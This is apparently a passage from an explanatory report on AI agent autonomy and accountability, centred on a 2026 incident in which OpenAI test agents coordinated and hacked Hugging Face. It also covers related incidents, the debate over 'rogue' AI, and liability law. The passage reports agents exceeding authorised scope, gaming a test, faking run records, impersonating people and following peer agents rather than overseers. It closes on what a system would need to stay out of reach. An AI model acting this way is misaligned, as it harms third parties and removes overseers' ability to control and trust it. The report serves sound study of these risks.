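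Part of the gap between an agent's 50% horizon and what operators let it do alone is also sensible caution about reliability, because few people would leave a machine alone with a job that it fails half the time. The agent in the earlier example, with its 12-hour horizon, has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. If an operator gives it ten such tasks in a row and each depends on the last, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

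Agents can probably still do somewhat more alone than users let them. Turn length rose steadily between model releases, which is hard to explain if users were already giving the models all the freedom they could handle. The gap also varies by task. An agent that OpenAI can trust to check a training run may fail at its next coding task, so the same user can give an agent too little freedom on one task and too much on another.

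### What the gap means for the two claims

The gap between what agents can do in tests and what they do at work fits the claim that they are tools. Much of it exists because operators still choose how freely agents act. Claude Code's users start with approval switched on and decide when to switch it off. Most of the actions Anthropic sampled involved a person in some way.

But part of the control comes from the model. On complex tasks, Claude stopped itself more often than its users stopped it, so those users were relying on a habit that Anthropic had trained into it. An operator can more easily require an agent to ask before paying for anything than to notice when it has misunderstood the job. If Claude had been trained to stop itself less often, the same users with the same settings would have had less control.

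Ability is necessary for AI agents to pose risks independently of their operators, but it proves little by itself. The models in AISI's tests broke into a hardened network because somebody told them to, and a long time horizon is just as useful to an obedient agent as to a disobedient one. But with safeguards off and nobody defending the network, people can no longer dismiss worries about GPT-6.2 Astra getting into computers it isn't supposed to use by saying that it isn't good enough. They have to argue instead that it wouldn't try or that somebody would stop it.

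The gap between what agents can do and what they are allowed to do also means that the risk could change quickly. A company needs months to train a more capable model, but a user can turn on automatic approval in a moment, and many do so as they grow used to the agent. Operators can therefore let an existing model do more of what it is capable of without a new release to prompt a safety review. Familiarity is a weak reason to allow this, because watching an agent handle hundreds of small jobs teaches a user little about how it behaves on a long one.

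## Have AI agents already acted outside what their operators authorised?

They have. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, but it had not told them to attack Hugging Face and had meant to keep them off the internet. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting.

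### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security holes. Each task specifies a weakness in a piece of software, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. However, ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

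OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test from 7 July, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of those that took part in the incident ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the programs that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone.

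Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied them all with software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

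### A mistaken belief about the score

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

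Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them even if they later retrieved the flag properly. Much of the work on the board therefore aimed to make cheating look legitimate. Agents tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records of their own runs, and interfere with the scoring.

The same belief led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60, but the investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

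This was an odd case of specification gaming because the agents did not raise their score. They worked for days to get past a check that did not exist, whereas the boat-racing program scored extra points.

### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board had little budget left, so it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget. The successor reasoned that it should delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced to the successor.

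Other agents specialised in searching for login details, maintaining shared tools or coordinating. They developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to pause and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help the others. The group wanted to run experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its task, so recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone ahead with the experiment.

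The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before carrying it out. Wijk and colleagues still think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. For instance, a lone agent cannot learn from an experiment that ends its own run, but here other agents got the results through the board. It is hard to tell how much this coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

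### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts that had been left exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and that afternoon another agent got the servers to run its commands. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board during this period, though some of those may have done so only briefly.

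According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained passwords and keys, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own test until 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents that had broken into its research computers.

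### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

Many of the agents knew that they had no permission to hack Hugging Face. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server. Another reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. In the sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. An early report by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have known that they were doing anything wrong. It cited Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account and said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts do support Carreira's point, since the agents were looking for information and had little interest in doing damage.

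These doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI reports that several refused and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen login details.

In one case, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, using an email account it had reached through a hacked system. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent complied. The agents therefore observed an ethical limit on one tactic while hundreds of them were breaking into a company. They also sometimes accepted permission from agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI describes one that paused because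 it judged its next step unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to reach anyone, but they did not look for a way. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents also worked on ways to conceal their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents meant these fakes to fool the scorer, and seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. But a faked record can mislead a human reader whatever its purpose, and a few agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

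### What people supplied and what the agents supplied

OpenAI supplied the goal of passing a hacking test, relaxed the safeguards, and started thousands of agents at once with a shared service that let them find each other. It also unintentionally gave them impossible tasks. Training probably contributed too. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents on some tasks, and it believes this led to the unauthorised communication. It also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced them.

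People also missed chances to intervene. An agent first left a note for others on 12 May, during training. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert found agents in an ExploitGym test using the software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

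The agents contacted each other, chose Hugging Face as the target, and planned and organised the attack without any person telling them to. Careless safeguards made the attack possible, but careless instructions do not explain it, because the instructions prohibited even the cheating that the attack was meant to support. The attack is therefore much better evidence for the independence claim than the trading programs or the robotaxis.

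The evidence that the agents had aims of their own is more mixed. Most were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. Of the 100 agents whose motives the AI model classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or login details, which are typical instrumental goals, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. One agent said it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the swarm. But the agents that sacrificed their own runs did the opposite of what one would expect from arguments about self-preservation, although an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to protect its run.

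The behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. ChatGPT users are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour, as long as those protections keep working.

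### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

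OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. It also let them quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore could not test, for example, whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if somebody had corrected their belief about the scorer.

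The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch the analysts lying but could not rule it out. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes from stored data and simple searches, but the findings about motives and deception depend much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

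### Other hacking tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the tests. The models mistook the real computers they found for part of the exercise.

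The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason. It gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
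- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence mostly supports it, since people had told the models to attack and misinformed them about the environment they were in. The conclusion fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising that the system was real.

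The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

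AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so they did not have to escape from anything. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI also had not explicitly told them what they must not do online. The case is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face. But an instruction to solve a hacking challenge does not explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

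About 8% of AISI's runs included unauthorised actions, compared with 0.004% of Anthropic's. AISI ran two challenges with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a huge variety of runs for cases in which a model had broken into something. The gap doesn't show that one set of models was 2,000 times worse, since both sets included Mythos 5. Neither figure is much help in predicting how an agent will behave when it is booking a trip or fixing a website with its safeguards on.

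### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR first assembled the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether agents inside AI companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. It excluded tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and it believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use.

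METR graded each case by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent knowingly overstepped and tried to hide it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. The faked entries in the Hugging Face transcripts suggest routine monitoring may soon miss some cases.

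The list gives examples of what agents have done, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do it. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and picked the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the reports Anthropic publishes about its new models, which may reflect how much Anthropic discloses more than how Claude behaves.

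Companies may also have failed to notice or report worse incidents. The four companies in METR's study (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could remove non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public.

### Reports from ordinary use

The largest counts of incidents come from outside the AI companies. The AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The observatory counts cases with clear evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing aims that people did not intend) or related behaviour. Eastern Eye reports that the cases range from minor rule-breaking to lying to users and bypassing requirements for human approval. Few would count as loss of control under the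 International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires a system to be outside anyone's control.

An earlier study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined conversations with AI systems that people posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the study found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts, with a 4.9-fold rise over the six months. According to Common Dreams, the researchers described the deception they found as largely low-stakes but saw in it the beginnings of more strategic and dangerous behaviour.

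The study's figures work out to about one incident per 260 transcripts, but this rate does not measure how likely an agent is to misbehave. It is inflated because people are more likely to post a conversation in which an AI system deleted their files than one in which it did as they asked. The study also misses some incidents, because users do not notice every deception and companies have little reason to post their own failures on X.

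The rise over time is also hard to interpret. More people were using agents each month and letting them do more, so the number of incidents would have grown even if the models had behaved no worse. The jump in July came when the Hugging Face attack was in the news, which may have made people more likely to recognise and report such behaviour.

A count of incidents per task in a random sample of ordinary work would be much more informative than the public counts. Anthropic came closer to this in its review of its hacking tests, because it searched a defined set of runs, but it looked for only one kind of incident. Its study of tool calls did sample ordinary work, but it did not measure whether users had authorised each action.

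## When an agent exceeds its task, is that autonomy or its operator's failure?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many headlines called them "rogue". Several critics objected that the word excused OpenAI. Others replied that the agents' own planning was the more important news, however careless the company had been. The two sides often argue about different things because they treat three questions as one: who set the agents' goal, who chose the attack, and who is responsible for it.

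### The case against "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In an interview broadcast as PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she blamed the escape on poor engineering. By her account, OpenAI had trained its models to attack computers and work together, set them an impossible task, and put them in a "sandbox" (an isolated space for running untrusted software) that a safety engineer would not recognise as one. She thinks talk of autonomy suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame and makes the models look powerful. She said a lone researcher whose experimental worm escaped from a flimsy sandbox would be in a lot of trouble.

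Khlaaf is largely right about what OpenAI did wrong. She slightly overstates the case when she says nobody was monitoring the agents. Staff had found an earlier message board in June and let the testing continue, which is arguably worse than not monitoring them.

She is less convincing about the agents themselves. She said that they did not "decide what to do" and were just pursuing an objective OpenAI had trained them to pursue. In July, according to Common Dreams, she wrote that people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions". But a faulty reward explains how a system came to behave as it does, and it can produce behaviour that nobody chose, as when OpenAI's racing boat went round in circles in a lagoon.

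The writer Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar case in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He prefers "off leash" to "rogue" because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards. He points out that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 different systems, when nearly all of them were one model run many times, so their agreement proves less than agreement among 1,200 people would. He calls them a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a term critics use for language models, which they say repeat patterns in their training text.

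Salvaggio accepts that nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face. He compares the system to a pinball machine, whose designers need to know how its levers can send the ball in unexpected directions. His point about copies makes the agents' cooperation less impressive, but it should not reassure an operator, because a fault in shared software can appear in hundreds of places at once, as it can in a fleet of robotaxis.

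OpenAI later disclosed more cases, in which agents that could not finish their tasks had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. The journalist Eoin Higgins then argued in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that these agents were unrestricted and so could not have been disobedient. His evidence that OpenAI had not forbidden hacking is thin, since it rests partly on a post by the company's chief executive that mentions only a review of agents' internet access. The argument also fails for the July attack, because the test's instructions ruled out getting the answer in any way other than the intended one. And a person sent to collect public statistics knows not to break into the statistics office, even if nobody has forbidden it.

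In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Yet he also writes that OpenAI's agents "impersonated humans" when they took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. They had created an account whose name matched the administrator's except for one Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". This is hard to describe without a verb like "impersonate". Moody also reports that researchers are increasingly worried and want AI development to slow down, so people can reject the word "rogue" and still take the danger seriously.

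### Was it a normal accident?

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents even if people manage them well. He called these "normal accidents" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. They are likely when the parts of a system interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong.

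Perrow was writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the water cooling it. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they produced a situation the operators did not understand.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the July attack. The idea partly fits, because a service meant only to supply software connected agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated, and hundreds of them joined the attack before anyone at the company understood what was happening. But Perrow's claim was about accidents that good management cannot prevent, and OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. If Khlaaf is right that basic precautions would have stopped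 the attack, it was an accident caused by neglect, not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

The essay's main comparison is with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer, intending to measure the size of the network. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. A Cornell commission concluded that he probably had not intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences. The accident led to the founding of a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The essay recommends similar teams for AI agents.

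The essay also warns against banning whole categories of experiment. Perrow drew a harsher conclusion, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The essay replies that society may accept accidents because it learns from them. This is reasonable as long as the accidents stay small enough to recover from, but people who fear more capable agents doubt that they will.

### The case that the planning is the news

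Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered the critics in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He argued that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them. He thinks the July attack shows both. Nobody programmed the agents to break into a company, but OpenAI had trained them to achieve objectives, and they are going to increasing lengths to do so.

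WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes a researcher named Shea-Blymyer, who called the attack "almost entirely self-directed" and was struck by the agents' choice of target. He compared OpenAI's test to locking a student in a room with orders to show how bad a person he can be, leaving for the weekend, and coming back to find him gone. The comparison implies that the agents were resourceful and that OpenAI was foolish.

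Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack for METR, had expected to find a few escaped agents. In remarks that Techdirt quotes, she says the "sheer scale" of the agents' cooperation and the number of messages they exchanged surprised her. She also thought the incident had gone a long way towards an AI takeover, a judgement that Khlaaf completely rejects. Khlaaf complains that METR's investigators speculated from the agents' messages and written reasoning without seeing the system logs.

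Shakeel Hashim, on the news site Transformer, has compiled timelines of the July attack, the wiki takeover and the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Because these cases happened at two organisations, they are harder to blame on one company's bad habits, though the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

People who stress the agents' autonomy do not usually excuse OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, asked people to imagine a chemical company announcing that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. He told The National (2026) that nobody would marvel at the chemical and everyone would demand accountability.

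### Goal, act and answerability

According to *AI Agents are not ready*, what is new about agents is that "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means". If that is right, knowing who set the goal does not tell us who chose the act. Neither fact settles who is responsible, because people are often responsible for things they did not choose. If a pet tiger bites a neighbour, the owner has to pay, even though the owner never wanted the bite and the tiger was not carrying out a task.

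| Case | Who set the goal? | Who or what chose the harmful act? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's runaway trades, 2012 | Knight | Nobody; old code ran by mistake | Knight |
| Cruise's robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Cruise | The car, using a response its engineers had planned | Cruise |
| The attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI | The agents | OpenAI |
| A pet tiger bites a neighbour | Nobody | The tiger | Its owner |

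In each case a person or a company is responsible for the harm, whether or not anyone chose the act. An operator can be fully responsible for an act it neither chose nor foresaw. Khlaaf's evidence of negligence is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it does not show that a person planned the attack. The agents' planning also does not reduce the company's responsibility.

The goal a person has set is not always clear. Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* suggests that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has given the agent a licence and not really defined a task. This applies to a lot of everyday use, such as asking an agent to sort out a messy inbox, but not to the July test, which defined success precisely.

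An agent can also exceed its task through a simple fault. In one case from the same article, a user asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what it would archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system then dropped the instruction. An agent cannot knowingly break an instruction it no longer has, so this case would be weak evidence for the independence claim. In the July attack, by contrast, many agents knew that their target was out of bounds.

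### Planning without consciousness

Planning does not require the hopes and desires that Higgins objects to attributing to AI. A navigation app plans when it compares routes, picks one and finds another if a road is closed, and nobody thinks it is conscious. In the same sense, the July agents planned when they divided up jobs and tried other approaches after one failed.

Khlaaf and Salvaggio give reasons to be careful about the agents' written reasoning. Khlaaf thinks the reasoning may imitate old message boards where hackers collaborated, and says nobody can judge the agents' intent without knowing their training data and rewards. Salvaggio argues that companies reward models for text that leads to correct answers, so words that keep a line of text going, such as "perhaps", become more common. The agent that first asked the others for help wrote "perhaps answer online?"

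Both explanations of where the plans came from could be true, but the agents still carried them out, and some of the plans worked. Newton adds that if models learn to behave like this from stories about hackers and dangerous machines, people should be more worried. For an operator, it matters most whether an agent will look for a way around an obstacle, as the July agents did.

### The responsibility gap

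The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for some of the harm they do. He reasoned that we normally hold people responsible for what they can control, and that to control a machine they must be able to predict roughly what it will do. An engineer who writes a lift's rules can do this. But a learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. The machine cannot take the blame either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap and thought society would have to live with it or give up such machines.

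The usual reply is that the law has long assigned liability for things people set in motion but cannot fully control. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a tiger and of rubble from dynamite blasting. In such cases the law applies strict liability, which means that whoever is responsible for the danger pays for the harm even if they took reasonable care. Weil thinks the law should treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

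This closes the gap for compensation. Matthias also asked whom it is fair to blame, which this does not fully answer, because a careful tiger owner may owe money without deserving blame. But an operator still chooses to start a machine it knows it cannot predict, and can deserve blame for that choice. OpenAI had warnings before July, so there is little gap in its case. The gap would be more serious if an agent harmed someone after its operator had taken every known precaution and had no warning.

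Naming a responsible person in advance is one way to avoid arguments after an agent exceeds its task. An article in Undark (2026) proposes that every agent should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what it may do and remains answerable even if it goes beyond that. This person would also have an absolute right to pause the agent or switch it off.

### Who would have to pay?

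An AI agent cannot be sued. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that in most countries only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties, pay damages or have an intention that counts in law. A court therefore has to trace an agent's act back to a legal person. Lawyers disagree about how to do this, and Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes three camps. One would treat AI as a product and ask whether it was defective. Another would ask, under negligence law, whether someone failed to take reasonable care. The third, like Weil, favours strict liability.

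A paper on Singapore's law tests the existing rules with a hypothetical case, summarised by the consultancy Access Partnership. A user asks a personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. When its usual route is blocked, the agent breaks into a cloud provider's servers. If the provider sues for negligence, it has to show that somebody should have foreseen the break-in and failed to take care. The user only wanted a place in a class. The company that trained the model may blame whoever built the agent's tools, who may blame the model. The paper concludes that existing law may cover many such cases, but that victims will struggle to prove what went wrong, who was responsible and whether the harm was foreseeable.

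*Acting with AI* similarly argues that agents create long, branching and partly opaque chains of causes that courts will find hard to follow. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless, but would still have to show whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face did not know whose agents it had locked out until days later.

Some legal scholars think existing law can address much of the problem. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for developing and releasing AI models, partly because it is flexible. Others want new rules. In October, Weil (2026) called for three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In December, Rossini (2026) found in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps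 remained, especially for the developers of models.

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Simon Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, writes that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes but faces harder questions when "delegation becomes loss of control". This distinction helps to explain the disagreement. A court can order a company to pay for damage or to stop an agent, but an order to stop the agent is useless if the company cannot stop it, and an order to pay fails if the damage is greater than the company can afford.

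### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and so broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's risky testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by the community.

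California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But Bonta also argues that the models behave unpredictably and often take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His case therefore depends on the agents acting in ways OpenAI did not direct.

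Bonta's word "foreseeable" and Cotra's surprise at what she found can both be right. OpenAI could have foreseen that agents trained to hack might get out and attack somebody, without foreseeing that 700 of them would organise an attack on Hugging Face. An operator can be at fault for failing to prevent a foreseeable kind of harm even if it could not have known who the victim would be.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he is also seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count them differently, but the orders could easily matter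 more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and Bonta's allegations were unproven. Even if he wins, the case may not settle who must compensate an agent's victim, because he is suing on behalf of the public, not Hugging Face.

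### Will ordinary engineering be enough?

Separating the questions about goals, acts and responsibility shows that the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. They still disagree about whether the methods that make other technologies safe will work for AI as it improves.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. In their view, people can control AI without first working out how to give a superintelligence the right values. Engineers already know how to limit what a program can reach, monitor it and build in fail-safes, and institutions can require companies to use these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations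 to adopt AI slowly in important work, because a system has to work reliably on smaller jobs first.

The July attack challenges that last argument. The research model reached another company's servers during a test, though nobody had decided it was reliable enough to be trusted with them. But the attack also supports their main point, because most of the safeguards that failed or were missing were familiar.

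Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, is optimistic about engineering but not about AI companies. She said that a badly built reactor can run out of control without being superintelligent, and that if AI has a runaway effect, "it's because we were negligent". She wants compulsory audits by independent inspectors, as in aviation and nuclear power, and thinks companies should stop building such harmful capabilities.

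Unlike a reactor, the July agents spent days looking for weaknesses. Computer security engineers have experience with this behavior because human hackers do the same. These engineers restrict access, keep watch and try to limit the damage when somebody gets in. However, they do not promise to keep out every skilled attacker, and Khlaaf herself says that security experts think about break-ins in terms of "not if, but when".

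A safeguard that was good enough for last year's model may also fail against this year's, or even partway through a single task. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI went wrong by judging the danger only once, at the start of the test. He wants operators to reassess an agent, and whether it should continue, whenever it gains a new ability or tool (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

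The July attack cannot settle this disagreement because it happened in an environment with weak safeguards. It shows that capable agents will get through poor defences, but not whether they would get through good ones. A fairer test would put the same agents behind the best containment engineers can build, with people monitoring them, and would be repeated with each new model.

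## Could operators stop a current system that kept going without permission?

Operators could probably stop such a system once they knew about it. Hugging Face locked out the last of its intruders within days in July 2026, and in September OpenAI staff ended an unauthorised run by hand. Both times the models were running on OpenAI's own computers, where an operator can most easily stop them. Stopping a system would be much harder if it had found somewhere else to run and could hide there, or move again when people searched for it.

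### What a system would need to stay out of reach

To stay outside human control, a system would need computers to run on, resources to keep running, the ability to carry out long plans, and a way to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

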